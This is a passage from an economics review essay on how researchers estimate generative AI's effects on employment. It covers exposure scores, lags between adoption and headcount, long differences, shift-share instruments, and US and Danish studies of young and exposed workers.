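*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) applies a continuous-treatment design to 85 groups of US occupations. It avoids the problem of rising use by treating each group's exposure score from Eloundou and colleagues as a fixed amount of treatment that starts with ChatGPT's release. The regression is the one above, with occupation groups in place of firms.

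The first outcome is Lightcast's count of online job postings from February 2021 to February 2025. The other two come from the US government's household survey and run to November 2025. They are the share of employed people who become unemployed each month and the share who leave the labour force.

An effect "per unit of exposure" is hard to interpret, so Hartley and colleagues convert it. They asked about 25,100 workers whether they used generative AI at work and used the exposure scores to predict adoption in each occupation group. They did not use reported adoption directly, because employers may push AI hardest where demand is already falling. The conversion changes the units but not the statistical significance. For occupations with predicted adoption 10 percentage points higher, they found:

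| Outcome | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Job postings | −2.7% | 2.7 |
| Monthly rate of becoming unemployed | +0.14 points | 0.12 |
| Monthly rate of leaving the labour force | +0.03 points | 0.07 |

None of these estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero. Hartley and colleagues contrast this with the fears of surveyed workers, who on average saw a 20% chance of losing their job to AI within two years. They say their estimates rule out anything close to large-scale displacement. That is fair for postings, where the confidence interval excludes falls of more than about 8%. It is less convincing for unemployment, where the interval allows an increase of up to 0.37 percentage points in a monthly rate of about 1.1%, which would mean a third more people losing their jobs each month. The postings data also end before most developers had access to agents.

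Hartley and colleagues need strong parallel trends to interpret $\beta$ as the effect of more exposure, and unlike many researchers they say so. They describe the assumption partly as requiring that occupations did not select into high exposure because of the expected effects. Occupations do not choose their exposure scores, but the assumption can still fail. If a given degree of exposure eliminates jobs in accounting and creates them in nursing, comparing the two will not show what more exposure would do to either. Their regression also fits a single straight line, so as a check they compared the most exposed quarter of occupations with the least exposed and found about 4% fewer postings, again statistically insignificant.

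The choice of exposure score made a bigger difference. With Anthropic's score instead of Eloundou and colleagues', a 10-point increase in predicted adoption was associated with about 11% fewer postings, significant at the 1% level. Hartley and colleagues reasonably give this result little weight because Anthropic's score draws on actual use, which may be highest where firms are already cutting costs. But they conclude that the null results hold with an alternative exposure score, which is true for the two job-loss rates but not for postings.

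### Exposure scores that disagree

In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut test how much the choice of exposure score matters by running the same regression with ten different scores, all of which draw on records of conversations with Claude or Microsoft's Copilot. The regression estimates whether employment fell more after 2022 among people in more exposed occupations. It uses 13.1 million observations for 2015 to 2024 from the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey.

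The employment coefficient varied by a factor of 1.9 depending on which platform data was used. With the earliest data from Claude's consumer service, an exposure score one standard deviation higher was associated with employment 0.12 percentage points lower. With data from fourteen months later, the difference was 0.22 points. Over those fourteen months, two-fifths of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking.

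Some of the spread may have other causes. Five of the ten scores cover only about two-thirds of the sample. A test narrowly failed to reject the hypothesis that all ten scores have the same coefficient for employment, though it did reject that hypothesis for wages and for labour-force participation. Six of the ten scores also fail a test for parallel trends before 2022, so none of the coefficients is a safe estimate of AI's effect, whichever score is best.

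Yin and Ogut trace the disagreement to who uses each platform. In simplified form, a score built from conversations measures

$$\text{true exposure} \times \frac{\text{occupation's share of conversations}}{\text{occupation's share of employment}}$$

Computing and mathematical occupations produce 32% of conversations on Claude's consumer service but make up 3.4% of US employment, so their second term is above 9, compared with about 0.08 for food preparation workers. The resulting errors are largest in computing, so the estimate also picks up anything else that happened to computing jobs after 2022, including the end of the technology hiring boom. Such events may also explain part of the 11% fall in postings that Hartley and colleagues found with Anthropic's score.

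Computing's share of conversations rises to 52% among Claude's business customers. Employment coefficients were positive for scores built from business use and negative for those built from consumer use. The positive coefficients were not statistically significant, so the evidence of a reversal is weaker than the change of sign suggests.

Yin and Ogut try to correct the scores by replacing each occupation's share of conversations with its share of employment. With Anthropic's score, the coefficient shrank by 93%, from −0.139 to −0.010 percentage points. With the score from Copilot, whose users are more like the overall workforce, it shrank by 42%. The −0.010 estimate is far outside the factor-of-1.9 range, so the choice of score can matter more than the factor of 1.9 implies.

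However, the corrected score partly measures the size of an occupation. The correction moves customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers, all very large occupations, to the top of the ranking in place of statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries. A coefficient near zero on such a score is not good evidence that AI had no effect.

Worker surveys do not depend on who uses a particular platform, but they do not agree with the platform scores. None of the scores has a rank correlation above 0.41 with the share of workers in each occupation who say they use AI at work. Yin and Ogut also compared several measures with official US projections of employment growth from 2024 to 2034. For each standard deviation increase in use, projected growth was 1.50 points lower for Copilot use, 1.74 points higher for ChatGPT use, and 1.67 points higher for use reported by workers.

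## Lags between adoption and headcount

Even if researchers knew exactly how much AI each firm uses, they would not know when to expect an effect on jobs. A firm that needs fewer people because of AI may take years to reduce its headcount, and by then it may be using a different tool. Researchers who measure employment too early will miss the effect, but if they wait, they may measure the combined effect of several tools.

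### Where the time goes

A firm can pay for AI long before its staff rely on it. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed Danish workers in late 2024. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, bought a company version and trained people to use it, 93% of workers had used a chatbot on the job, but only 28% used one daily.

Regular use of AI affects headcount only after the firm changes how it organises its work. If a lawyer drafts contracts twice as fast, the firm still needs as many lawyers until managers hand out cases differently or decide not to replace someone who leaves. Even then, headcount falls only as people leave, unless the firm dismisses them. Researchers also have to wait for the data. Humlum and Vestergaard's March 2026 paper, for example, uses employment records that end in December 2024.

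Publication delays make results older, not wrong, and researchers can avoid the delay between purchase and use by dating adoption from regular use. They cannot shorten the time firms take to reorganise. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggested that some firms may even cut hiring before they adopt anything.

### From fewer hires to a smaller workforce

The delay between hiring and headcount is easy to calculate. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, hires 25 people a month and loses 2.5% of its staff a month, so that its size is stable. AI then leads it to hire 22.5 a month for good, a cut of 10%. Headcount $m$ months later is

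$$H_m = 900 + 100 \times 0.975^m$$

| Months after the cut | Headcount | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 993 | 0.7% |
| 12 | 974 | 2.6% |
| 24 | 954 | 4.6% |
| 36 | 940 | 6.0% |
| 60 | 922 | 7.8% |
| In the end | 900 | 10% |

The firm takes 27 months to get halfway to its new headcount. A study that can detect only headcount falls of 2% or more will find no effect for almost nine months, even though hiring fell by a tenth on the first day.

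How quickly a cut in hiring reduces headcount depends on how often people leave. If a firm that had been replacing everyone who left lost 1% of its staff a month, a 10% cut in hiring would reduce headcount by 1.1% after a year. At 5% a month, it would reduce headcount by 4.6%. Two industries that cut hiring by the same proportion in response to AI could therefore show effects on headcount that differ by a factor of four after a year.

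The decline is slow here because the firm chose a small, permanent cut in hiring. The fastest way to reach 900 employees without dismissing anyone would be to stop hiring for just over four months, then resume at 22.5 hires a month. A study of the first quarter would then find a 100% fall in hiring, and a study of the following year would find a 10% fall, though the firm's target was 900 employees throughout.

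### One regression, two sets of lags

Economists often estimate delayed effects with a distributed-lag regression, which includes past values of the treatment as well as the current one. With two generations of tool, each needs its own terms:

$$Y_{it} = a_i + l_t + \sum_{k=0}^{K} \beta_k C_{i,t-k} + \sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k A_{i,t-k} + u_{it}$$

Here $Y_{it}$ is headcount as a percentage of its level before AI. $C_{it}$ switches from 0 to 1 when firm $i$ adopts a chat assistant, and $A_{it}$ does the same for agents. Each $\beta_k$ is the effect added $k$ months after the firm adopts chat, so the total effect after $m$ months is $\beta_0 + \beta_1 + \dots + \beta_m$. The $\gamma_k$ are the corresponding effects for agents.

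If adopting chat caused the 10% cut in hiring above, $\beta_1$ would be −0.25, $\beta_2$ would be −0.24, and later terms would keep shrinking toward zero as the sum of all the terms approached −10. If the firm took a year to reorganise first, the first twelve terms would be zero. A researcher who set $K$ at 12 months would then find almost no effect before the last coefficient, which would combine all the later effects into one number.

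The regression can separate the effects of the two tools only if firms moved from one to the other at different speeds. Suppose every firm added agents exactly 24 months after chat. Then $A_{i,t}$ would equal $C_{i,t-24}$ in every row, and no calculation could distinguish the immediate effect of agents from the effect of chat after two years. In real data the overlap is only partial, so the regression produces an estimate for each effect, but these estimates may be very imprecise even if their sum is precise.

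This regression, like the ordinary event-study regression, assumes that every cohort responds along the same path. It also assumes that agents have the same effect whether or not a firm has used chat. It cannot estimate effects that no firm has had time to experience. At the end of 2026, hardly any firm had used agents long enough to show their effect on headcount after three years.

### Long differences

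A simpler approach is to compare each firm's headcount at the start and end of a period of several years. This long difference gives effects time to appear without the need to model the delay. It works well when the treated firms went through one change and no similar change followed.

AI adopters rarely stop at one tool. Suppose that chat reduces headcount by 2% once its effect has matured. Agents have reduced it by 1% so far, at firms that have them, and will eventually reduce it by 6%. Of the firms that adopted chat early, 80% now have agents, compared with 30% of the firms that never adopted chat. A researcher who compares the two groups to measure the effect of chat gets

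$$-2 + 0.8 \times (-1) - 0.3 \times (-1) = -2.5$$

| | So far | Eventually |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of chat | −2 | −2 |
| Effect of agents where firms have them | −1 | −6 |
| Average effect of both tools on chat adopters | −2.8 | −6.8 |
| Average effect of agents on comparison firms | −0.3 | −1.8 |
| Long-difference estimate | −2.5 | −5 |

The estimate of −2.5% overstates the effect of chat and greatly understates the eventual effect of agents. It also isn't the total effect of AI on the adopters, because some of the comparison firms have agents too. Waiting for more data makes it a worse measure of chat. If the shares of firms with agents stay the same, the estimate doubles to −5% while the effect of chat remains at −2%.

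A regression of headcount on chat adoption three years earlier has the same flaw. It would give −2.5% as "the effect of chat after three years", and a reader might conclude that chat takes a long time to affect headcount. In principle, comparing only firms without agents would fix the problem, but that would leave only a fifth of the chat adopters, and firms that bought chat early but refused agents may not be typical of chat adopters.

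### When the same places are hit again and again

Economists who study immigration faced this problem before AI researchers did. They wanted to know whether immigrants reduce local wages, but immigrants tend to move to cities where wages are already rising. Researchers therefore predicted each city's arrivals from the number of people arriving nationally from each country and where earlier immigrants from that country had settled, since recent local conditions should not affect either. They then estimated the effect on wages using only these predicted arrivals, which economists call a shift-share instrument.

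*Shift-Share Instruments and the Impact of Immigration* (Jaeger, Ruist and Stuhler, 2018) showed that the shift-share method mixes short-run and long-run effects. New arrivals may lower wages at first, but businesses then invest in the area and wages recover over the following decade. However, the same US cities keep receiving immigrants. Since the 1980s, the correlation between a city's predicted inflow in one decade and in the previous one has been between 0.96 and 0.99. A comparison of high-immigration and low-immigration cities therefore combines the fall in wages after the latest arrivals with the recovery from the previous ones.

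If wages eventually recover in full and the instrument is equally correlated with all earlier inflows, the estimate approaches

$$\beta \times (1 - r)$$

where $\beta$ is the true short-run effect and $r$ is how strongly the instrument predicts the previous decade's arrivals relative to the current decade's. With $r$ at 0.9, the estimate is a tenth of the true effect. Above 1, it has the wrong sign. In US data, Jaeger and colleagues find that the ratio fluctuates around 1 and sometimes exceeds it.

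To correct for this, they include both the current and the previous decade's inflow and use a separate instrument for each. This needs a period when the pattern of arrivals changed, and they found only one in the United States, the 1970s, when the mix of immigrants' home countries shifted. For that decade they estimated a larger initial fall in wages than the usual method gives, followed by a recovery that in some versions of the estimate was about as large as the fall.

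AI also seems to reach the same firms and occupations repeatedly, but the after-effects may not reverse. Suppose the firm that cut hiring by 10% did so after adopting chat. In the third year it loses another 14 jobs because the earlier hiring cut is still reducing headcount. If it adds agents at the start of that year, those 14 losses will look like an effect of agents in a comparison with firms that have neither tool, even if agents have no effect. A check for parallel trends should catch this case, because the firm had already lost 19 jobs the year before. The check is less reliable when one tool's delayed gains offset the next tool's early losses. Jaeger and colleagues make this point about wages, which can look flat before the study period because a fall and a recovery overlapped.

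### Two decades of computing in US commuting zones

*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues, 2023) applied long differences to an earlier era of AI. The study divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, groups of counties that approximate local labour markets, and measured changes from 2000 to 2010 and from 2010 to 2020. Because no survey recorded AI use in each zone over that period, the researchers inferred it from the growth of 19 computing occupations, including software developers, data scientists and network administrators, relative to the zone's total employment in 2000.

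Bonfiglioli and colleagues used a shift-share instrument because local booms could increase both computing jobs and overall employment. The instrument combines the national growth of computing jobs in each industry with each zone's industry mix in 1980. In zones where the AI measure grew by one standard deviation more, the employment rate grew by 1 percentage point less over the decade. By this estimate, AI reduced growth in the employment rate by 0.6 percentage points per decade in a zone with average adoption, though they caution against treating that figure as a true counterfactual.

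They checked whether long-running local trends could explain the result. AI adoption after 2000 did not predict employment changes between 1980 and 2000. When they compared each zone only with itself across the two decades, the coefficient was −1.30 instead of −1.59. These checks make it unlikely that the zones were on different permanent paths, but they do not establish whether employment in the 2010s was responding to that decade's technology or still adjusting to the technology of the 2000s. The instrument uses the same 1980 industries in both decades, so a zone's predicted exposure changes only when AI spreads to different industries. To apply Jaeger and colleagues' remedy, researchers would also have to include each zone's exposure in the previous decade.

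The endpoints are also a problem. The 2010 figures pool surveys from 2007 to 2011, which include a deep recession, and the 2020 figures pool surveys from 2017 to 2021, which include a pandemic. Both events hit some places harder than others. Growth in the number of programmers is also a loose measure of AI. Counting only data scientists gave an effect of about the same size, but they made up only 0.01% of national employment in 2020. The study is reasonable evidence that employment grew more slowly where computing work expanded faster, but it provides little evidence of how quickly any one technology affects jobs.

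### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising work can also make a useful technology look harmful at first. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, computers and AI, benefit firms only after they redesign their processes and train their staff. Factories took a generation to benefit fully from electricity because their owners first had to rethink the layout.

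Official statistics mostly miss this kind of investment. Suppose a firm of 100 people takes 5 of them off their normal work for a year to redesign how everyone else uses AI. The firm has built something valuable, but the statistics show 100 workers producing what 95 used to produce, so productivity seems to have fallen by 5%. When the new process later raises output, the gain is counted as productivity growth because the investment was not recorded. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low at first and too high afterwards. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate that counting such investments related to computer hardware and software would put US productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017.

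The theory is about productivity, though people sometimes apply it to jobs. It doesn't predict whether headcount will rise or fall. A firm might hire extra people to install AI and need fewer later, or cut staff during a difficult transition and expand once the new process works.

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied US manufacturers using Census Bureau surveys covering 2017 and 2021. Factories that used more AI were less productive at first and shed workers. Over the four years, however, greater AI use went with employment growth of 0.8%, while employment in the sector as a whole fell by 1.5%. The growth figures cover only businesses that survived, which makes the later results look better. McElheran and colleagues also do not know what year each business adopted AI, so they cannot date the turning point. If office AI follows the same pattern,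 a firm could be adding staff because of its first tool while cutting staff because of its second, and a researcher might find no effect.

### No effect in Denmark, or none yet

Humlum and Vestergaard have unusually good data for studying these delays. Working with Statistics Denmark, they surveyed people in 11 occupations that AI could affect strongly, from software developers to teachers. About 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024. The researchers linked the answers to monthly government records of everyone's pay, hours and occupation, which let them compare chatbot users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

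Two years after ChatGPT's release, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots had not reduced total hours, and their share of early-career workers had changed by no more than a third of a percentage point relative to other workplaces. Nationally, that share had fallen by about 0.6 points from a base of about 8%. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that workplaces encouraging chatbots could account for at most 0.14 points of the fall.

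Workers' tasks did change. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with active AI initiatives had taken on new tasks, compared with 8% where the employer had done nothing. Roughly a third of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI's output or making sure its use followed the rules, and about a quarter involved building AI into existing work. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported new work because of AI, much of it dealing with students who used it. Most users said they spent the time they saved on other parts of their job.

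Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. Between November 2022 and December 2024, the time they worked in their latest occupation rose by about 4% of a full-time job more than it did for non-users. This could mean that chatbots help people enter new fields, or that people who have just changed jobs need chatbots more. The 2024 survey recorded use after many of the moves had happened, so it cannot easily distinguish between these explanations.

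#### The case for a small effect

The simplest reading is that chatbots had little effect on employment or pay. People who used them every day earned no more than they otherwise would have, and neither did people who were already using them in 2023 and so had longer to benefit. Danish firms can hire and fire fairly easily, so rigid employment rules don't obviously explain the lack of effect. Hiring and departures should also respond before headcount does, and Humlum and Vestergaard found no change in job creation and destruction or in the kinds of people who joined and left.

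#### The case for "too early"

Humlum and Vestergaard lean towards the J-curve, with firms still absorbing AI by rearranging tasks. Their estimates do not rule out an effect on headcount that is still building. Their survey did not record when each person or workplace adopted chatbots, so the two years run from ChatGPT's release, and many employers restricted chatbots at first and encouraged them only later. If a workplace had cut hiring by 10% in mid-2024, the turnover assumed above implies that its headcount would have been down only 1.4% by December. That is inside the 2% limit, even though headcount would eventually fall by 10%. The cut in hiring would equal 0.25% of employment a month, while their estimates for job creation and destruction rule out only effects above 0.5%.

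The gap in AI use between the two groups was also modest. About 7% of workers used chatbots daily where employers did nothing, compared with 18% where employers encouraged chatbot use but did no more. If daily use cut the hours a firm needed from a worker by 10%, the 11-point gap would reduce total hours by only about 1%.

The 2% limit on earnings effects also depends on a correction for earlier trends. Chatbot users' earnings were already growing slightly faster than other people's before ChatGPT, and the main estimate assumes this would have continued. Without that correction, the month-by-month estimates rule out only effects above 3%. The correction is sensible, but it also removes part of any effect that builds up gradually. Including the trend reduces the estimated change in occupations from 4% in the month-by-month estimates to 1.3%.

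#### Telling the two readings apart

The most direct way to test whether the effect is small or the study was too early is to follow the same firms for longer. If the effect is small, the gap between adopters and other firms should stay near zero. If the study was too early, hiring should fall first and headcount should follow, sooner at firms with high staff turnover than at firms where people stay for decades. Firms that reorganised work around AI should also show larger changes than firms that only bought it. Researchers would also need to know which tools each firm was using, because a gap that opened only after firms switched from chatbots to agents would not show that the study was too early to detect an effect from chatbots.

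In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) of Denmark's central bank used an official survey to identify firms that first adopted AI in 2023, then followed their monthly employment records. They compared each firm's employment with its previous trend and measured how much further adopters fell behind than non-adopters. The gap was 6% after two years and 11% by late 2025. It came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and appeared only among adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff. Employment in occupations exposed to AI was 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations.

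This is imperfect evidence for the "too early" reading. The two studies define adoption differently and cover different sets of firms, so the later one does not simply extend the earlier one. The gap also widened faster in 2025 than before, which a single cut in hiring cannot explain. After such a cut, the firm of 1,000 loses fewer jobs each year (26, then 19, then 14). Hiring at the Danish adopters must have fallen further, perhaps because they had finally reorganised or had started using agents. Part of the gap could also be an error in the benchmark. If small adopters had been growing unusually fast before 2023 and would have slowed down anyway, the expected path would be too high and the gap would grow every year even if AI had no effect. A steady error like this could explain part of the 11%, but not why the gap widened faster in 2025.

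The gap also overstates the number of jobs lost if other firms hired the people that adopters did not hire. Signe Krogstrup, one of the central bank's governors, suggested that this had happened (Xinhua, *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI*, 2026). Bonin and colleagues found no clear effect on employment across the economy and attribute only about a quarter of the job losses in AI-exposed industries to adoption.

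## Studies that date the shock to ChatGPT's release

Researchers who don't know when each firm adopted AI often give every occupation the same start date, November 2022, and compare occupations by exposure score. A typical regression is

$$Y_{it} = \eta_i + \theta_t + \sum_{\tau} \phi_\tau \, (D_i \times \mathbf{1}\{t = \tau\}) + v_{it}$$

where $D_i$ is occupation $i$'s exposure score. Each $\phi_\tau$ measures how much more the outcome had changed in exposed occupations by period $\tau$, relative to a base period before the release. A common start date avoids forbidden comparisons.

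The design needs two other assumptions. The first is that nothing else affected exposed occupations differently from other occupations at about the same time. That is hard to believe for 2022, when US interest rates rose sharply, technology companies cut back their hiring and many offices made remote work permanent. The second is that the date is right. If AI began to affect employment only in 2024, any divergence in 2023 had another cause, but the estimated effect of AI would still include it.

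### Payroll records from ADP

The best-known study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. It follows a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure score.

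They find no economy-wide displacement. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by 10% in the other three. If employment in the exposed occupations had also grown by 10%, there would have been 110 young workers in them in 2026 for every 100 in 2022. There were 89, a shortfall of 19% (1 − 89/110).

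Experienced workers show no comparable gap. In a regression comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, employment growth was 18 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25, 5 points lower for those aged 26 to 30, and at most about 3 points lower for every older group. Only the difference for the youngest group is statistically significant. The decline came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, since young workers in exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs.

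The study's headline figure has risen with each version, partly because the method changed. The August 2025 version reported a 13% decline, and the November version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), reported 16%. Both figures came from a regression that compares occupations within the same firm and month, while the 19% comes from a simple comparison of growth rates. By that simpler measure, the shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later.

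The within-firm regression has become less convincing since Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they match job titles to exposure scores and filled in missing occupations. Under the August 2025 sample rules, the estimate for the most exposed fifth shrank from −11.7 log points (roughly, percent) to −5.3 and is no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the next fifth went from −10.5 to −12.8 and remains significant. Under looser sample rules, the two groups show declines of 6.8 and 11.3 log points, both significant.

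The gap is also much larger at ADP's clients than in national data. From 2022 to 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 13.2 points relative to the least exposed fifth in the ADP sample. In the American Community Survey it fell by 2.2 points, with a confidence interval from −5.5 to +1.1. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial firms, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. These firms make up about a third of the ADP sample but only about a fifth of the survey's. The sources disagree most about education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing faster. Changes in the Census Bureau's survey weights explain some of the discrepancy, since the unweighted gap is 4.7 points. But the 19% figure describes large, office-based employers better than it describes the country.

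Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive facts and do not claim to have estimated AI's effect. They have nevertheless tested several other explanations by adding controls to the regression. The table gives the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed occupations for workers aged 22 to 25, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets:

| Control | Firms observed since 2018 | Firms observed since 2021 |
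|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) | −17.4 (3.8) |
| Remote work | −15.2 (4.6) | −18.5 (4.7) |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
| All three | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

The education control makes the most difference. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, or demand for graduates fell for some other reason, the lower figures are closer to AI's effect. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that AI may affect graduates' jobs in particular, since it is good at the written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach. In that case the control removes part of the effect they want to measure. The data can't easily settle this, because at most 35% of workers hold degrees in any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

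### Interest rates and the technology slowdown

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), both economists at Google, blame interest rates for the decline. Their main evidence is timing. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, and job postings in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. Almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for companies.

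They also show how a general hiring freeze could look like a problem specific to the young. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers of each age from 22 to 65, and employers hire nobody for a year. The 22-year-olds turn 23 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by 25%, from 400 to 300. Older groups keep their size because younger workers age into them. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that postings for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

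Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their estimate barely changes when they control for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. AI-exposed occupations are on average less sensitive than others on the index they use, because construction and similar work is the most sensitive. But the index is based on interest-rate changes before 2020 and mainly captures effects on goods-producing industries, as they acknowledge. It may be a poor measure of how interest rates affected software companies that had expanded while borrowing was cheap.

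Their other test is stronger. The estimate hardly changes when they drop computer occupations, and shrinks only slightly when they drop technology firms. These results also count against a related explanation, a 2022 tax change that stopped US firms from immediately deducting software development costs. They do not rule out a slowdown across finance and professional services. Together with the information sector, those industries employ about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

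Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single shock in 2022 could produce four years of decline. If everyone in the example above joined at 22, and hiring fell permanently by 20% in 2022, the youngest group would shrink by 20 workers a year until 2026. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21 and in occupations that need no degree, where ageing should affect exposed and unexposed jobs more equally.

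Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) have also conceded part of the argument about timing. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, they report that the decline becomes significant only in 2024 in the within-firm regression, which removes shocks that hit a whole firm. They attribute the earlier decline at least partly to causes other than AI. The later date makes an AI effect more plausible, since firms had time to adopt the technology. It also means that the 19% shortfall, which is measured from November 2022 without controls, includes some losses that AI did not cause.

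### Remote work

The effects of remote work are harder to separate from those of AI because the jobs people can do from home are mostly the jobs AI could affect. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, found a rank correlation of 0.77 between exposure to remote work and exposure to AI across 683 occupations. Software developers rank near the top on both measures and electricians near the bottom. Remote work could reduce junior hiring because inexperienced people learn from colleagues nearby and are harder to supervise from a distance.

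Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They estimated how the junior share of new hires changed with each kind of exposure, first separately and then in one regression. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then ran the same specification on the ADP data. The table gives the change in the junior share since 2019 or the years up to it, in percentage points, for an occupation with exposure one standard deviation higher:

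| | Lambert and Schindler: alone | Together | ADP data: alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI exposure | −1.34 | −0.41 | −1.06 | −1.52 |
| Remote-work exposure | −1.69 | −1.42 | −0.32 | +0.59 |

The first two columns compare 2023–2025 with the years before the pandemic, and the last two compare 2025 with 2019. In Lambert and Schindler's data, AI exposure on its own picks up much of the effect of remote work:

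$$-1.34 \approx -0.41 + 0.66 \times (-1.42)$$

The 0.66, implied by the coefficients in the table, is how much remote-work exposure rises with AI exposure. A study that left out remote work would attribute the whole −1.34 to AI.

The result reverses in the ADP data, where the effect of AI exposure is the one that remains when both exposures are included. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the difference to the samples, since ADP's comes from payrolls and the other from online professional profiles. But they also defined junior hires by age, while Lambert and Schindler used the seniority of the job, so the samples may not be the only reason. With both exposures included, the AI coefficient in the ADP data was already −0.64 in 2022, and nearly all of that year came before ChatGPT's release. About two-fifths of the 2025 figure therefore predates the supposed start of treatment.

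Lambert and Schindler also find that firms that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later reduced the junior share of their hires and job advertisements by 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points relative to firms with similar exposure. That supports a role for remote work, though firms that allow it also tend to adopt AI sooner, according to earlier research that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite.

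Remote work also has a timing problem as an explanation, because it spread in 2020 and the junior share fell later. Lambert and Schindler, who date the break to late 2022, suggest that firms changed their hiring only once emergency arrangements had become permanent. The economist David Deming, in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, discusses the same graph and puts the start of the decline in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. The two dates differ by most of a year, which is a problem for any argument that relies on the exact month.

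### Earlier recessions

Young workers usually suffer most when hiring slows, so the recent gap may not be unusual. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* tests this by applying today's exposure scores to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, when generative AI did not exist. The data cover industries in 21 states. The measure is a triple difference, which takes the change in employment among young workers in exposed industries relative to other industries, and subtracts the same comparison for workers aged 35 to 44. In log points, for the period up to late 2025:

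$$(-14.3 - 8.2) - (2.3 - 7.0) = -17.8$$

The corresponding figures are −16.8 for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and −19.3 for 2008–2009. The differences between the three are smaller than their standard errors. A large relative loss for young people in AI-exposed work is therefore not a distinctive sign of AI.

In both earlier recessions, exposed industries shed older workers as well as young ones. This time, older workers' employment in those industries appears to have grown slightly, though the increase is not statistically significant. The recent figure is also low compared with periods without a downturn. Something unusual has happened to young people in these industries without a general collapse in employment, but the cause could be AI or a hiring slump confined to office work.

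Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't discuss this comparison in the August revision. Their most relevant evidence is on how people use AI. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 points lower for each standard deviation increase in how much people used Claude to automate an occupation's tasks. Use that complements workers was not significantly associated with young workers' employment. A recession would not obviously produce that pattern. But the usage data come from 2025 and 2026, after the decline had begun, so they may partly reflect how employers had already reorganized the work.

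### Programmers and industry shocks

In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), Federal Reserve Board economists Crane and Soto use the government's monthly household survey to track "coders", people in occupations where programming is an important skill. Coders make up about 3.7% of US employment. Their employment grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release and by about 1% a year afterwards.

To check whether coders simply worked in struggling industries, they calculate how coder employment would have grown if it had kept pace with other employment in each industry:

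$$z_t = \sum_i s_{i,t-1} \, g_{i,t}$$

Here $s_{i,t-1}$ is the share of coders who worked in industry $i$ in the previous period, and $g_{i,t}$ is the growth of that industry's employment, excluding coders. Suppose 60% of coders work in an industry that grows by 1% and 40% in one that grows by 3%. The expected growth in coder employment is then 1.8%. If it actually grows by 1%, the 0.8-point shortfall is specific to coders.

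With this control, Crane and Soto find that annual growth in coder employment is about 3 percentage points lower than before ChatGPT, so weakness in the industries that employ coders cannot explain most of the slowdown. The control assumes that an industry shock affects all of the industry's occupations by the same proportion. Higher interest rates might break that assumption, because a software company that postpones a new product needs fewer programmers but about as many accountants. The comparison also assumes that growth of nearly 5% a year would otherwise have continued.

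Crane and Soto were unsure when an AI effect would begin, so they repeated the version without the industry control after dropping 2022 and 2023. This reduced the estimated slowdown from 3.9 points to 3.3. The result doesn't depend heavily on the choice of start date, so it can't show that the slowdown began with ChatGPT rather than with the rate rises eight months earlier.

### Two tools for doubtful pre-trends

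Most of these studies find that exposed occupations were already trending differently from less exposed ones before November 2022. Researchers can respond by building a better comparison group or by calculating how large a violation of parallel trends would overturn the result.

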